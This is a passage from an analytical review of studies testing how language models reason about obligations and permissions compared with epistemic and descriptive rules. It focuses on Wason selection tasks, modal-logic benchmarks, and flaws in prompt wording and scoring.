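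The models were similarly inconsistent on the epistemic problems, usually in the other direction. Four of the five accepted "certain, so possible" more often than its contrapositive. On the contrapositive, GPT-4o scored 30% when the content contradicted common sense, 100% when it was sensible, and 95% when it used made-up words.

Holliday and colleagues found inconsistencies of this kind too. Models generally agreed that "might not" means the same as "not must", yet many accepted an argument when it used one phrase and rejected it when it used the other. When the researchers asked leading models three related questions in one conversation, the consistency of the answers depended heavily on the order of the questions.

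Part of the problem with norms may be the wording. Ozeki and colleagues expressed permission in five ways: "it is permissible to", "it is acceptable to", "you are permitted to", "you are allowed to" and "you can choose to". The last suggests that the act is optional. One premise was that you must take care of your health, and the conclusion was that you can choose to do so. GPT-4o answered that the conclusion did not follow because an obligation leaves no choice.

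That is a reasonable reading of the English sentence. Ozeki and colleagues say the inconsistency often comes from how a problem expresses permission, and both errors they print for this pattern involve "can choose to".

If the five wordings were equally common, a model that rejected only "can choose to" would score 80%. With worked examples, GPT-4o scored between 80% and 85% on each type of content, so rejecting that phrase could roughly account for its errors. Without examples it scored 57%, so it was probably rejecting other wordings too.

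Even "you are allowed to" can suggest that an act is optional. A person who hears "you are allowed to pay your taxes" may well wonder whether payment is compulsory. The contrapositive doesn't give this impression, because an act described as forbidden is clearly not required.

Dropping this pattern as unfair to norms brings the average gap between norms and epistemic problems to almost exactly zero. But models did better on norms in the contrapositive, and dropping that pattern as well puts norms about 4 points behind again. With only eight patterns, the size and even the existence of a small gap depend on which patterns the test includes.

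A cleaner test would state the same obligation in both forms and use "permitted" throughout. Ozeki and colleagues illustrate the inconsistency with such a pair, about an obligation to answer a question, but do not report separate scores for pairs like it. Their other examples of the two patterns concern different acts, such as looking after one's health and lying in court.

### Two premises and the word "not"

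Among two-premise arguments, the models had more trouble with those that contained a negation. When the arguments were about norms, GPT-4o was always right about modus ponens, which has no negation. On modus tollens, which involves negation, it scored 67% when the rule began with "all" and 92% when it began with "if".

Ozeki and colleagues report that denying the antecedent was even harder. The exact scores are uncertain because their detailed tables give the same numbers for this pattern and for affirming the consequent. If those numbers belong to affirming the consequent, as the text suggests, GPT-4o's overall score implies that it got only about 48% right on denying the antecedent, no better than guessing.

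In one of these problems, people who want to drive a car must have a driver's license, and you do not want to drive a car. Both Llama models concluded that you are not obliged to have a license, even when given worked examples. The mistake is natural, because people who say that one group must do something often mean that everyone else is exempt.

Ozeki and colleagues conclude that negation affects difficulty more than whether an argument is valid. This holds for the two-premise task, but negation alone does not make a problem hard. With one premise, models were 93 to 100% accurate at inferring that an act which is not mandatory may be left undone. The pattern models found hardest, "obligatory, so permitted", contains no negation.

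GPT-4o's advantage on norms in this task also needs some correction. The biggest difference was on modus tollens with "if", where the model scored 92% on norms and 37% on epistemic problems. The epistemic version has the form "if p, then it is certain that q; it is not certain that q; so not p." Ozeki and colleagues count this form as valid, but Holliday and colleagues list it as controversial.

Their example is a dog called Fido who is either inside or outside, but we don't know which. If Fido is not inside, then Fido must be outside. But it is not true that Fido must be outside, because he might be inside. By modus tollens, it would follow that Fido is inside, which we do not know. The inference fails because "must" here depends on what we know, and supposing that Fido is not inside changes what we know. Whether Mia has to submit an assignment does not usually depend on anyone's knowledge,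 so the norm version is less open to this objection.

A model that rejects the epistemic version may therefore be marked wrong despite reasoning well. Without this pattern, only GPT-4o still does much better on norms, and its advantage falls from 15 points to 10. GPT-4o-mini's advantage falls from 6 points to 2, and Phi-4 goes from less than a point ahead on norms to about 4 points behind.

### Believable norms and worked examples

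The experiment varied how believable the norms were, so it also bears on the view that content explains how well models reason. With one premise, GPT-4o scored 94.0% on norms that agree with common sense, 87.3% on norms with made-up words and 72.3% on norms that contradict common sense.

All five models tested by Ozeki and colleagues did best on norms that fit common sense. Ozeki and colleagues describe Phi-4 as an exception that did best on norms contradicting common sense, but in their detailed results it scored 88.0% on norms that fit common sense and 75.9% on those that contradict it. The summary table seems to have the two scores swapped.

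The effect is smaller on the eight shared patterns, which exclude Ross's paradox because it appeared only with contradictory and made-up content. On these patterns, GPT-4o scored 96% on sensible norms and 86% on contradictory ones. Its epistemic scores were almost the same, at 97% and 86%. These scores support the view that believable content helps with norms, but it seems to help just as much with other subjects.

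The pattern was less regular with two premises. Llama 70B scored about 71% on all three types of content, and the smaller Llama did better on contradictory norms (67%) than on sensible ones (61%).

Norms with made-up words also test the schema account, since no training text could have made them familiar. On the shared patterns, the five models averaged 82% on these norms and 89% on their epistemic counterparts. Nearly all of the difference came from one pattern, "obligatory, so permitted", and the averages on the other seven were 89% and 90%. A schema could still help models reason better about norms than about arbitrary rules, but these results show no such advantage over reasoning about certainty and possibility.

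GPT-4o did much better with worked examples, scoring 97.0% on norms with one premise and 92.3% with two. With one premise, it now did better on norms than on epistemic problems, as did GPT-4o-mini and Llama 70B. But the prompt included an example of every pattern with the expected answer, including Ross's letter. GPT-4o's score rose from 65% to 100% on the three disputed patterns, but only from 91% to 96% on the shared ones. Much of the improvement therefore came from learning which answers the researchers expected. Ozeki and colleagues also warn that models may just have matched the form of the examples.

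The examples did not help every model. On norms with two premises, Phi-4 fell from 76% to 67%, and the smaller Llama fell from 56% to 47%, which is below chance.

Chain-of-thought prompting raised GPT-4o's scores on two-premise problems from 78% to 86% for norms and from 63% to 77% for epistemic problems. On one-premise problems, it helped little with norms overall and sometimes caused serious errors. For example, GPT-4o's score fell from 72% to 32% on inferring that if an act is not permitted, you are obliged not to do it. Ozeki and colleagues attribute such losses to mistakes in the intermediate steps.

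With chain-of-thought prompting, four of the five models scored 5 to 15 points lower on norms than on epistemic problems on the shared single-premise patterns. GPT-4o-mini scored about the same on both. The smaller Llama had the largest gap, but this isn't visible in the main results table because the chain-of-thought column repeats the model's score with worked examples (73.3%) instead of the 51.7% that the detailed results imply.

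None of this contradicts Abe and colleagues, whose models all did better on norms in the card task. Both experiments included Llama 70B. It did 10 points better on norms than on arbitrary rules when choosing cards, but equally well on norms and epistemic problems when judging single-premise arguments on the shared patterns. The choice of comparison may not be the only reason for this difference, because choosing cards and judging arguments are different tasks. Still, a model can do better on norms than on rules about musical instruments without doing better on norms than on other sensible subjects.

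### When the logic changes

Standard deontic logic is one of the modal logics, which all deal with some form of "must" and "may" but accept different principles. The table shows what five of these principles would mean for norms.

| System | Characteristic principle, read as a claim about norms |
|---|---|
| K | None beyond the basic rules that all five systems share |
| D (standard deontic logic) | Whatever is obligatory is permitted. |
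| T | Whatever is obligatory actually happens. |
| S4 | As in T, and whatever is obligatory ought to be obligatory. |
| S5 | As in T, and whatever is permitted ought to be permitted. |

T, S4 and S5 suit other kinds of necessity but not norms, because they imply that nobody ever breaks a rule.

*ModalBench* (2026) tests three models on 1,500 problems covering all five systems, both in formal symbols and in ordinary language. With chain-of-thought prompting, the models were 73 to 91% accurate. They did worst on K, at 65 to 75%. Two of the three did significantly better in ordinary language than in symbols, including Qwen3-235B, which improved by 18.4 points. Wording can therefore make a large difference even when the logic stays the same.

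The models also tended to reason as if S5 applied when it did not. In K, they over-applied S5's distinctive principle, the Euclidean axiom, by as much as 56 points. Applied to norms, that principle would lead a model to infer "parking ought to be permitted here" from "parking is permitted here", although a city may allow parking where it should not. Ozeki and colleagues could not have detected this mistake, because none of their problems put one "must" or "may" inside another.

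Telling a model which principles to use does not always help. *Same Formulas, Different Semantics* (Andrieu and Sileo, 2026) tested newer models on pairs of problems with identical premises and conclusions but different stated rules, so that the correct answer changed. A model scored on a pair only if it answered both problems correctly. A model that used only the stated rules and ignored the argument could score up to 50% on the main set of 160 pairs.

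DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra scored between 2.5% and 25% without their reasoning mode, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored 65% without its own. The low scores were mostly due to models not changing their answers when the rules changed. Switching on reasoning raised V4 Flash's score from 4.4% to 88.1% on the same prompts.

When the prompt left out the rules, the models' answers best fitted familiar modal logics such as K or T. K does not allow the inference from "obligatory" to "permitted", and T treats every obligation as fulfilled, so neither is a good default for norms. The problems were about neutral statements such as "the signal is active", and a model might choose more suitable assumptions when it recognises that a text is about duties. But legal and contractual duties can conflict, and a model that always assumes they cannot would wrongly conclude that whatever a contract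 requires is also permitted.

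## Norms or familiarity: a study that varied both

Most card experiments compare a familiar norm, such as the drinking-age rule, with an arbitrary rule about letters or symbols. A better score on the norm could mean that models, like people, reason better about norms, or only that they reason better about familiar content. The two explanations predict different results only for unfamiliar norms and for familiar rules that are not norms.

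Seals and Shalin wrote problems of both kinds. The table shows four of their rules.

| | Familiar link | Unfamiliar link |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | If a person is driving, they must have a driver's license. | If a person is driving, they must have a book bag. |
| Not a norm | If the equipment is a laptop, it must have a plastic keyboard. | If the equipment is a laptop, it must have a grass keyboard. |

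If norms help, models should do better on the top row than on the bottom row, in both columns. If familiarity helps, they should do better on the left column than on the right, in both rows. Comparing only the license rule with the grass keyboard rule can't show whether norms, familiarity, or both help, because the license rule should be easier in all three cases.

### 350 problems in matched sets

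Seals and Shalin used 350 problems. They wrote 325 and took 25 from an early version of Lampinen and colleagues' study. Each of the four cells had 35 problems, and they call the problems in these cells "realistic". They wrote the problems in matched sets that were nearly identical except for the feature under test, so that an unusually hard topic would affect each cell about equally.

Another 140 problems reversed the two halves of a rule, as in "if the equipment has a grass keyboard then it must be a laptop". Seals and Shalin call these "shuffled", but Lampinen and colleagues use that word for rules that join halves of different rules, such as one linking doctors to parachutes. The last 70 rules were arbitrary, such as one linking a type of food to an outdoor activity. These also came with a neutral sentence of context, so the problems about norms did not have the advantage of a longer introduction.

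The four main models were Guanaco, MPT, BLOOM and Falcon, each with about 7 billion parameters. They had to choose exactly two of the four cards, so a random guess would be right one time in six.

Like Lampinen and colleagues, Seals and Shalin measured how probable each model found each pair of cards and corrected for pairs that it would favor whatever the question was:

score = P(answer, given the problem) / P(answer, given a neutral prompt)

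Suppose a model gives one pair a probability of 4% both after reading the problem and after the neutral prompt. It gives another pair 3% after the problem and 1% after the neutral prompt. The first pair is more probable after the problem, but the problem didn't raise its probability, so it scores 1. The second pair scores 3, so it counts as the model's answer.

### Norms helped, but familiarity made no detectable difference

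The models solved roughly 30% of the problems about social rules, compared with 70% or more for people. The models did better on social rules than on non-social ones, and among the realistic problems, their odds of a correct answer were about three times as high for social rules. The non-social examples also contain "must", so that word alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

A rule's familiarity made no detectable difference. Seals and Shalin had expected it to, because models learn from words that occur together, and "driving" occurs with "license" far more often than with "book bag".

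Reversing a social rule cut the models' odds of a correct answer by almost four-fifths. Seals and Shalin compare this to Cosmides's finding on switched rules. But Cosmides's participants gave the logically wrong answer because they chose the cards that would reveal a cheater, and a low score does not show that the models chose those cards too.

The models also reacted to the format of the problem in ways that people do not. In three alternative formats, the prompt described the front of each card, what kind of thing was on the back, or both. This information should make the task clearer, but it did not help. On realistic rules, the four models averaged about 26% in the original format, 20% with the fronts described, and 17% in the other two formats, which is no better than guessing. (The detailed table labels these rules as social, but it contains scores such as 15% and 18%, which are impossible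 with 70 problems, so it must cover all 140 realistic rules.)

People almost always choose at least one card from the first half of the rule, whatever the rule is about, but how often the models did so depended on the content and the format.

### How much the null result can show

The result on familiarity is weak evidence about better models, because these models did so poorly and a familiar topic may not be enough to help a model that cannot do the task. In the original format, they averaged about 16% on arbitrary rules and 19% on reversed ones, both close to chance. Without the correction for generally favored answers, they averaged 12 or 13% even on realistic rules.

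The experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. Each model answered 70 familiar and 70 unfamiliar realistic problems. At about 25% accuracy, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups is about 14 percentage points for each model. Combining the four models would reduce that margin to about 7 points at best, because they all answered the same problems.

The same experiment detected a benefit from social rules, so the null result for familiarity is evidence against a very large familiarity effect in these four models. Familiarity could still matter for models that can solve the task.

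Even the benefit from social rules may be limited to the four main models. Seals and Shalin also tested nine others, with up to 40 billion parameters, and describe the overall pattern as similar. But with the same scoring and the original format, these models got only 14 to 21% of the realistic rules right. Of the eight with scores for both realistic and arbitrary rules, six did slightly worse on the realistic ones.

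### Problems with the categories

Some of the rules do not fit their labels well. Abe and colleagues point out that Seals and Shalin give no explicit criterion for calling a rule social. Abe and colleagues' own definition, which relies on words such as "must" and on whether the rule regulates an action, would change some of the labels.

In the sample problem for a familiar social rule, the rule is that if a customer is over 25, they can drive a rental car. The cards show a 27-year-old, a 15-year-old, someone driving a rental car and someone riding the bus.

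| | Cards |
|---|---|
| The standard answer (p and not q) | 27 years old, riding the bus |
| The cards that could reveal an underage driver | 15 years old, driving a rental car |

The rule only gives permission, so a 27-year-old on the bus doesn't break it. A sensible attendant would check the 15-year-old and the driver, but would get no credit for that answer. The standard answer would catch an underage driver only if the rule were reversed to "if the customer can drive a rental car they must be over 25".

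If many social rules had this form, the scores would underestimate how well models handle norms, and the comparison with people who solved the drinking-age problem would be unfair. The license rule does not have this flaw, so probably only some of the rules had it.

The unfamiliar social rules are also of two kinds. A rule that drivers must have a book bag is new but possible to follow, while a rule that customers over 25 must be in elementary school conflicts with common knowledge about schools. Lampinen and colleagues separated these two cases, and the models they tested did well when a norm was merely odd but poorly when it contradicted a real one. Averaging over both kinds could hide an effect that occurs in only one.

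### Unfamiliar norms in newer models

Abe and colleagues' experiment provides better evidence on unfamiliar norms, because some of the models they tested can solve the task. The larger gpt-oss model got all 80 norms right, including arbitrary ones such as the rule that a visitor must enter a room when a lamp is on. This counts against the idea that familiarity alone explains performance, because few texts are likely to describe anyone breaking such a rule.

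Weaker models may still depend on familiarity. Only three of the nine models chose the right cards for a norm that requires a guard to unlock a door if it is sunny. All three were reasoning models with nearly perfect scores on norms overall. Abe and colleagues chose this problem to illustrate errors, so it may be unusually hard. Separate scores for the familiar and the strange norms would show whether the weaker models did worse on the strange ones.

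The experiment also tests only three of the four combinations. Its descriptive rules are all arbitrary, with no familiar ones such as the rule about laptops and plastic keyboards. It can therefore show that models do well on unfamiliar norms, but not whether they would do equally well on familiar rules that are not norms.

The familiarity account still has a good defense, because the lamp rule is new but made of familiar parts. "Must" appears in many texts about people who did not do what they had to do, and entering a room or unlocking a door is an everyday action that people can fail to do. A model could have learned from many other rules to connect "must enter" with "stayed out". It would not have had similar examples to learn from for a rule about multiples of 3 and musical instruments.

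Lampinen and colleagues report three further results that help to assess this reply:

- Familiar parts do not seem to make the cards easier to understand. The researchers asked Chinchilla which card fitted each half of a rule, for example whether "surgeon" or "janitor" better matched "work as a doctor". It did about equally well on realistic and arbitrary rules.
- Worked examples with realistic norms helped Chinchilla most on other realistic norms and on odd ones like the rule about doctors and parachutes. This suggests that the model treated familiar and odd norms as the same kind of problem.
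- A familiar norm is not always easy. People and models all did surprisingly badly on the ordinary rule that skydivers must have a parachute.

The first two results fit both the reply and the idea that models have learned a general schema for requirements. The reply makes these two accounts hard to distinguish, because if "familiarity" includes knowing how requirements work in general, it predicts an advantage on almost any norm, as the schema account does.

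The accounts would still differ on norms whose actions are also unfamiliar. A card problem could compare the rule that anyone who "gorps" must "blick" with the rule that anything that gorps also blicks. A schema triggered by the form of an obligation should help with the first rule, while knowledge of doors, guards and visitors should help with neither. Lampinen and colleagues' nonsense rules do not test this because they describe properties of cards, not obligations.

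### Have models memorised the puzzles?

A model might know the rule that bars check ages, and it might also have read the drinking-age problem with its solution. Both kinds of familiarity would raise its score, but only the first would be evidence of how it reasons about norms.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, describe earlier evidence of this problem. Binz and Schulz found that GPT-3 did as well as people or better on some classic psychology tasks, but that small changes in wording could make it do much worse. This is probably because GPT-3 had seen the original tasks in training.

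Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi gave seven models twelve tasks, including Wason's puzzle and a version that people find easier. They repeated each task ten times and checked the reasoning as well as the answer. Across all the tasks, 36% of the responses from Google's Bard were correct with sound reasoning, and another 23% were correct with faulty reasoning. For GPT-4, the figures were 69% and 12%. A model that has memorized the solution but can't derive it would likely give a correct answer with faulty reasoning, although a lucky guess would look the same.

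Other results are harder to explain by memory alone. The same model often gave different answers to the same problem, whereas a well-memorised answer should be stable. On the easier version of Wason's puzzle, Bard once correctly identified the two items to turn over but gave only one in its final answer.

Memorisation would not necessarily give norms an advantage. Wason's original puzzle, about vowels and even numbers, is as famous as the drinking-age problem, so a model that had memorised both would do equally well on them. Norms would have a misleading advantage if a study compared a famous norm with a new arbitrary rule.

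Seals and Shalin, Lampinen and colleagues, and Abe and colleagues all wrote new problems, which reduces this risk. But a model may still have learned the general method of turning over the p card and the not-q card. This method works for every rule of the form "if p then q", so it should raise scores on both norms and arbitrary rules. It could explain a gap between them only if models recognise when to use it more easily for norms, perhaps because so many published examples involve norms.

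None of these experiments compares the drinking-age problem with a disguised copy, which could keep the logic but replace beer and the age of 21 with a restriction that no textbook uses. However, if the model scored lower on the copy, that might just be because the new rule is less familiar.

A better test would change the correct answer. Suppose the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be *under* 21, and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. The correct cards are now beer and 25. A model would choose beer and 16 if it recited the famous solution, or if it applied the real law instead of the one in the prompt, as some may have done with the skydivers and wetsuits. Researchers could distinguish these two causes by also reversing well-known laws that have never featured in a famous puzzle. If models made this mistake much more often with the drinking age than with those laws, memory of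 the puzzle would be the likely cause.

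## Whether the two versions of the card task are equally clear

Using new problems protects against memorised answers, but the comparison could still be unfair if the norm problems are easier to understand. In Abe and colleagues' experiment, the sample prompt leaves out a fact about the cards that matters for descriptive rules but hardly matters for norms. A solver who reads the descriptive rules strictly should turn more cards than the answer key allows, and would lose the point.

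Abe and colleagues do not discuss this possibility, but they publish how often each model turned each card, so readers can check whether the models' mistakes fit it.

### What could be behind the triangle

The rule in the sample prompt is "If a symbol is a spiral, then the opposite side is a primary color." The four cards read "Spiral", "Triangle", "Red" and "Green", and the expected answer is the spiral and the green card.

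That answer is right if every card has a symbol on one side and a colour on the other, but the prompt does not include that condition. The triangle card might have a spiral on its back, which would break the rule because the side opposite the spiral would be a triangle and not a primary colour. A strict reader should therefore turn the triangle too.

Experimenters usually prevent this problem by telling people what kinds of things are on the cards. In the version Klauer and colleagues describe, people learn that each card has a number on one side and a letter on the other, and the rule itself refers to "the letter side" and "the number side". Stenning and van Lambalgen (2001), in *Semantics as a Foundation for Psychology*, call the statement about the cards the "background rule", which people have to take on trust while they test the other rule.

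The version of the task about norms does not need a background rule. If a card says that the lamp is off, nobody expects its back to say that it is on, because both sides describe the same situation.

### The extra cards a literal reader would turn

Abe and colleagues use the cards 7, 8, b and B and a rule about prime numbers and small letters to illustrate their four patterns. A literal reader would turn a card if anything at all on its back could break the rule.

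Rules that begin with a "not" are also ambiguous. "Not prime" could mean only non-prime numbers, such as 8, or any side that does not show a prime number, including one that shows a letter.

| Rule | Expected answer | Extra cards, broad reading | Extra cards, narrow reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| If a number is prime, the opposite side has a small letter. | 7, B | 8 | 8 |
| If a number is prime, the opposite side does not have a small letter. | 7, b | none | none |
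| If a number is not prime, the opposite side has a small letter. | 8, B | 7, b | 7 |
| If a number is not prime, the opposite side does not have a small letter. | 8, b | B | none |

The card showing 8 could break the first rule, because it could have a 7 on its back, and that 7 would have no small letter opposite it. The card showing b can't break the rule, because any prime number on its back would have a small letter opposite it.

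The 8 cannot break the second rule, even if it has a 7 on its other side, because an 8 is not a small letter. The B cannot break it either, for the same reason. Reading the rule literally therefore gives the expected answer.

Under the third rule, the 7 could have an 8 on its back, which would have no small letter opposite it. On the broad reading, the b matters as well, because it is not a prime number. The rule then requires a small letter on its back, and there might not be one.

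The 7 cannot break the fourth rule, because the side opposite its hidden face is a 7, not a small letter. On the broad reading, the B could break the rule, because it is not a prime number and its back might have a small letter.

The broad reading is natural for some of the rules, such as one that begins "If a card does not show a musical note", which is literally true of a card showing the word "Fast". It may seem far-fetched, though, for "if a number is not prime".

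### The cards that the reasoning models turned

The next table shows how often the four reasoning models turned each unnecessary card on descriptive rules with the zero-shot prompt. Each pattern has 20 rules, and the prime-number rule is used as the example for all of them. Cards in bold are those a literal reader would turn under the broad reading.

| Rule | Unnecessary card | gpt-oss 20B | gpt-oss 120B | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B |
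|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime: small letter | **8** | 25% | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| | b | 10% | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| Prime: no small letter | 8 | 5% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| | B | 0% | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Not prime: small letter | **7** | 10% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| | **b** | 40% | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Not prime: no small letter | 7 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | **B** | 60% | 45% | 50% | 55% |

Across their 320 answers, the four models turned 102 unnecessary cards. A literal reader would also have turned 91 of them, or 89%. If the models had picked unnecessary cards at random, that share would have been about 50%.

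The models turned the unnecessary letter, the one that already fits the second half of the rule, 6% of the time when the rule began "if a number is prime" and 43% of the time when it began "if a number is not prime". All four models showed a large increase. The broad reading predicts this because it counts a letter as "not prime", which makes the letter relevant only under the second rule. Matching bias and confirmation bias do not predict it, because a "not" in the first half does not change whether the letter fits the second half or whether the rule names it.

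One of the problems that Abe and colleagues print shows the same thing. Its rule is that a card without a musical note has no word for a feeling on the other side, and the cards show a musical note, a percent sign, "Sad" and "Fast". Both gpt-oss models turned over the percent sign, "Sad" and "Fast". Abe and colleagues find this answer hard to interpret as confirmation bias, but a literal reader would choose the same cards, because "Fast" is not a musical note and so must not have a word for a feeling on its back.

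The worked examples in the few-shot prompt did not remove the effect. On the fourth pattern, the models still turned the unnecessary letter 35% to 60% of the time.

### Where the literal reading fails

The prediction is clearly wrong for the 7 in the third pattern. A literal reader would turn it every time, but the models turned it in only 3 of 80 answers. They turned the 8 in the first pattern in 20 of 80, although both cards call for much the same reasoning.

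The broad reading has an odd consequence in the third pattern. The 8 is not prime, so a small letter must be on its back. But a small letter is not a prime number either, so the side opposite it should also have a small letter, and that side has the 8. The card therefore breaks the rule whatever is on its back, and so does the B. A solver who noticed this might reject the broad reading and return to the narrow one. The prediction would still fail, because the narrow reading also requires turning the 7.

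The rates are also far below 100% where the prediction does fit. A model that always read the rules literally would turn the extra card every time. In another printed problem, multiples of 3 must have a musical instrument on the opposite side, and the cards show 9, 11, "Violin" and "Bicycle". The 11 could have a 9 on its other side, so a literal reading requires turning it too. Yet all four reasoning models gave the expected answer, 9 and "Bicycle", while Llama 3.3, a non-reasoning model, gave the literal answer. This suggests that the reasoning models read the rules literally some of the time at most.

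A rival explanation is that a "not" in the first half of a rule makes the rule harder. *Misinterpretation of conditional statements in Wason's selection task* (Osman and Laming, 2001) found that people often misjudged rules containing negatives, and Osman and Laming advise against using negatives in any conditional that matters. But if the models were only confused, they would probably turn the unnecessary number as well as the unnecessary letter. On the rules that began with a "not", they turned the letter in 68 of 160 answers and the number in 3.

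These results also bear on the exception to matching bias that Abe and colleagues report, in which the reasoning models seem to prefer unnecessary cards that a descriptive rule did not name. Each figure behind this exception is an average over two patterns. For example, Qwen3 32B's 33% for unnamed cards in the second half averages 10% in the second pattern and 55% in the fourth.

A reader who always took the rule literally would have no such preference, because the extra cards would be named in one pattern and unnamed in another. The exception arises because the models followed the literal reading less often in the third pattern, where both extra cards are named. The literal reading therefore explains much of where the models chose unnecessary cards, but it doesn't explain the exception by itself.

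### The gap where the ambiguity makes no difference

In the second pattern, the literal answer and the expected answer are the same, which allows another test. If the ambiguity lowers scores on descriptive rules, the gap between norms and descriptive rules should be smaller in this pattern than in the others.

Abe and colleagues do not give accuracy for each pattern, but their card-by-card figures narrow it down.

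| Model | Gap on "if p then not q" (points) | Gap on the other three patterns (points) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B | 5 | 38 |
| Qwen3 32B | 15–25 | 43–47 |
| Qwen3 14B | 15–30 | 50–55 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 35–45 | 22–25 |

For the three strongest models, the gap is much smaller in the pattern where the ambiguity makes no difference. The larger gpt-oss got 19 of 20 descriptive rules right in that pattern, compared with 37 of 60 in the others.

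This is not conclusive, because matching bias also leads to the right answer in this pattern, which has only 20 problems of each kind.

A literal reading of the rule does not explain the smaller gpt-oss model's results. Its gap was larger in the second pattern, mainly because in 45% of those problems it failed to turn the card that could break the descriptive rule, which a literal reader would always turn.

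### Weaker models leave out cards

The same objection applies more strongly to the five models without reasoning training. On descriptive rules with no "not", a literal reader turns the 7, the 8 and the B. These models turned the B, the card that people usually miss, at most 15% of the time. They turned the b, which a literal reader leaves alone, 40% to 90% of the time. Matching bias explains these choices better than a literal reading does.

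They could have misunderstood "opposite side" in another way. Gebauer and Laming (1997), in *Rational Choices in Wason's Selection Task*, gave 68 people six card problems in a row and let them turn the cards. People commonly took "one side" and "other side" to mean the top and the underside. On that reading, the rule about primes means only that a *visible* prime has a small letter beneath it, so the 7 is the only card worth turning. Many people also read "if" as "if and only if", which would make the b worth turning too.

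Most participants then chose cards consistent with the rule as they understood it. When Gebauer and Laming presented the misreadings as the rules, people did much better than they usually do on the task. Stenning and van Lambalgen are less sure that this shows good reasoning from a misread rule. Nobody told the participants whether they were right, so they may simply have repeated their first answers.

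Misunderstanding "opposite side" is unlikely to be the main problem for the smallest Gemma, one of the weaker models. On the problem about multiples of 3, it turned only the 9, which fits the top-and-underside reading. But it also turned only the "sunny" card for the norm about the guard who must unlock a door, and that norm does not mention sides.

### Does the wording of the sides matter to people?

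Most of the descriptive rules that Abe and colleagues print, including the one in the sample prompt, refer to the "opposite side", but none of the norms do. This could matter even if a solver knows what is on every card. To apply such a rule, the solver still has to work out which side is "opposite", which depends on whether the visible or the hidden side meets the condition. Stenning and van Lambalgen point out that ordinary norms, such as a rule that hikers who stay overnight must bring firewood, don't require this step.

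The evidence from people is mixed. Stenning and van Lambalgen review experiments from 1984 by Wason and Green, who showed people only the two cards that relate to the second half of the rule. People did worse when the rule said that cards with a triangle on one half "are red on the other half" than when it said "All triangles are red". They did much better with "All the triangles have a red patch above them", which also describes two separate parts but doesn't mention halves. That comparison is between two different experiments, so other details may have contributed.

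Stenning and van Lambalgen found no effect of wording in their own classroom experiment. They gave each of 81 students one of four wordings of the rule about vowels and even numbers. Two wordings referred to both sides of the card, as is usual, and one of these added "face or back" to make the reference explicit. The other two specified which side had the vowel and which had the number.

In one of the four wordings, the rule was that a card with a vowel on its *back* had an even number on its *face*. With the cards A, K, 4 and 7, the right answer was the 7 alone. None of the 18 students given this wording chose that answer, and eight chose the A and the 4, the usual wrong answer to the standard puzzle. Results did not differ significantly between the four wordings.

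If the literal reading explains why the reasoning models chose extra cards, their mistake differs from that of these students. The students failed to follow the rule as written because they overlooked a change in the wording that should have altered their answers. The models would also lose marks, but they would have followed the rule as written and responded to a possibility that the experimenters had not intended.

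### Asking whether a norm "holds true"

The sample prompt has a second problem, which affects norms. Its question, whether a rule "holds true", suits a description better than an obligation, since breaking a norm does not make it false.

The two versions also differ in whether one card can affect the need to turn another. Stenning and van Lambalgen note that a card obeys or breaks a norm whatever the other cards show. When the question is whether a rule is true, one counterexample shows that it is false, so a person may wonder whether they still need to turn a second card. One of their participants said that if the A had an odd number on its back, there would be no need to turn the 4.

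Small changes to a question about a norm can affect how people answer it. In *Competent Deontic Reasoning*, Beller and Bender (2012) re-examined Cheng and Holyoak's problem about "action A" and "precondition P". Across earlier experiments, people solved 74% of problems about concrete norms and 58% of problems about abstract norms like this one.

Beller and Bender suspected that the wording was partly to blame. In the original task, people are asked to check that a regulation "is being followed". The card for someone who has not met the precondition can reveal only a violation, because the rule applies to that person only if they have taken the action. People who look for rule-followers may therefore ignore that card.

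In three experiments with 450 students, Beller and Bender compared the original card task with versions that stated a single rule more clearly and asked whether each person "violates" it. Performance was better on the reworded versions, but these changed several things at once, so the experiments do not isolate the effect of any one phrase. The original task already explained what was on the cards, so that explanation did not cause the improvement.

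Rewording the question does little to help people when the rule is arbitrary. Stenning and van Lambalgen report that telling people to look for violations of an abstract rule did not, by itself, make them much more likely to turn the not-q card. They also found that asking which cards "obey" the rule about vowels did not help.

The phrase "holds true" does not seem to have hurt the strongest models, three of which got 98% to 100% of the norms right. This counts against the idea that they read the descriptive rules literally. No card could show that a norm is literally false, and the prompt allows an answer of no cards, yet these models chose the cards that could reveal a violation.

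One possible reply is that solvers look for a better interpretation of the question about a norm because it makes little sense when read literally. They have no reason to do this with the question about the triangle, which makes sense as written.

Weaker models had more room to improve on norms, and a question about violations might have helped them. If so, the phrase "holds true" in the prompt may lower scores on norms and narrow the gap between norms and descriptive rules. The prompt's other flaw, the missing information about the cards, widens that gap by lowering scores on descriptive rules.

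### A sentence that would settle it

The simplest fix is to add a sentence such as "Each card has a symbol on one side and a color on the other." The triangle card could then no longer have a spiral on its other side. Naming the sides in the rule, as in Klauer and colleagues' version, would also help, because a letter could then not count as a number that is "not prime".

No published experiment appears to have tested this change on reasoning models. In the closest one, by Seals and Shalin, describing what kind of thing was on the back of each card did not improve accuracy, but the models did badly in every format. They also had to choose exactly two cards, as did the people and models in Lampinen and colleagues' study. A literal reader who wanted to turn three cards would have had to drop one, so neither experiment could detect the problem.

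If the sentence only stopped the models from turning unnecessary cards, the gaps for the three strongest models would shrink to between 5 and 16 points, as they do when extra cards are not counted as errors. If the models still turned those cards, ambiguity about the hidden sides would not be the reason. The reasoning the models write before answering could also provide direct evidence, since a model that turned the triangle because there might be a spiral on the other side would probably mention this.

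A more thorough test would use the same four cards for a norm, "if the lamp is on, the visitor must enter the room", and a description, "if the lamp is on, the visitor enters the room". Neither rule mentions an opposite side, and the cards are equally clear for both. Researchers could then ask, separately for each rule, whether any card shows a case that does not fit it.

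## What training for step-by-step reasoning changes

In Abe and colleagues' card experiment, the four reasoning models did better on norms than on descriptive rules by an average of 35 percentage points zero-shot, compared with 20 for the other five models. If models did better on norms only because they reasoned poorly about everything else, the reasoning models should have had the smaller gap. Part of the difference between the two groups comes from the weakest models' low scores on everything and from the reasoning models' extra cards. No model appears both with and without reasoning training, so the experiment cannot isolate the training's effect.

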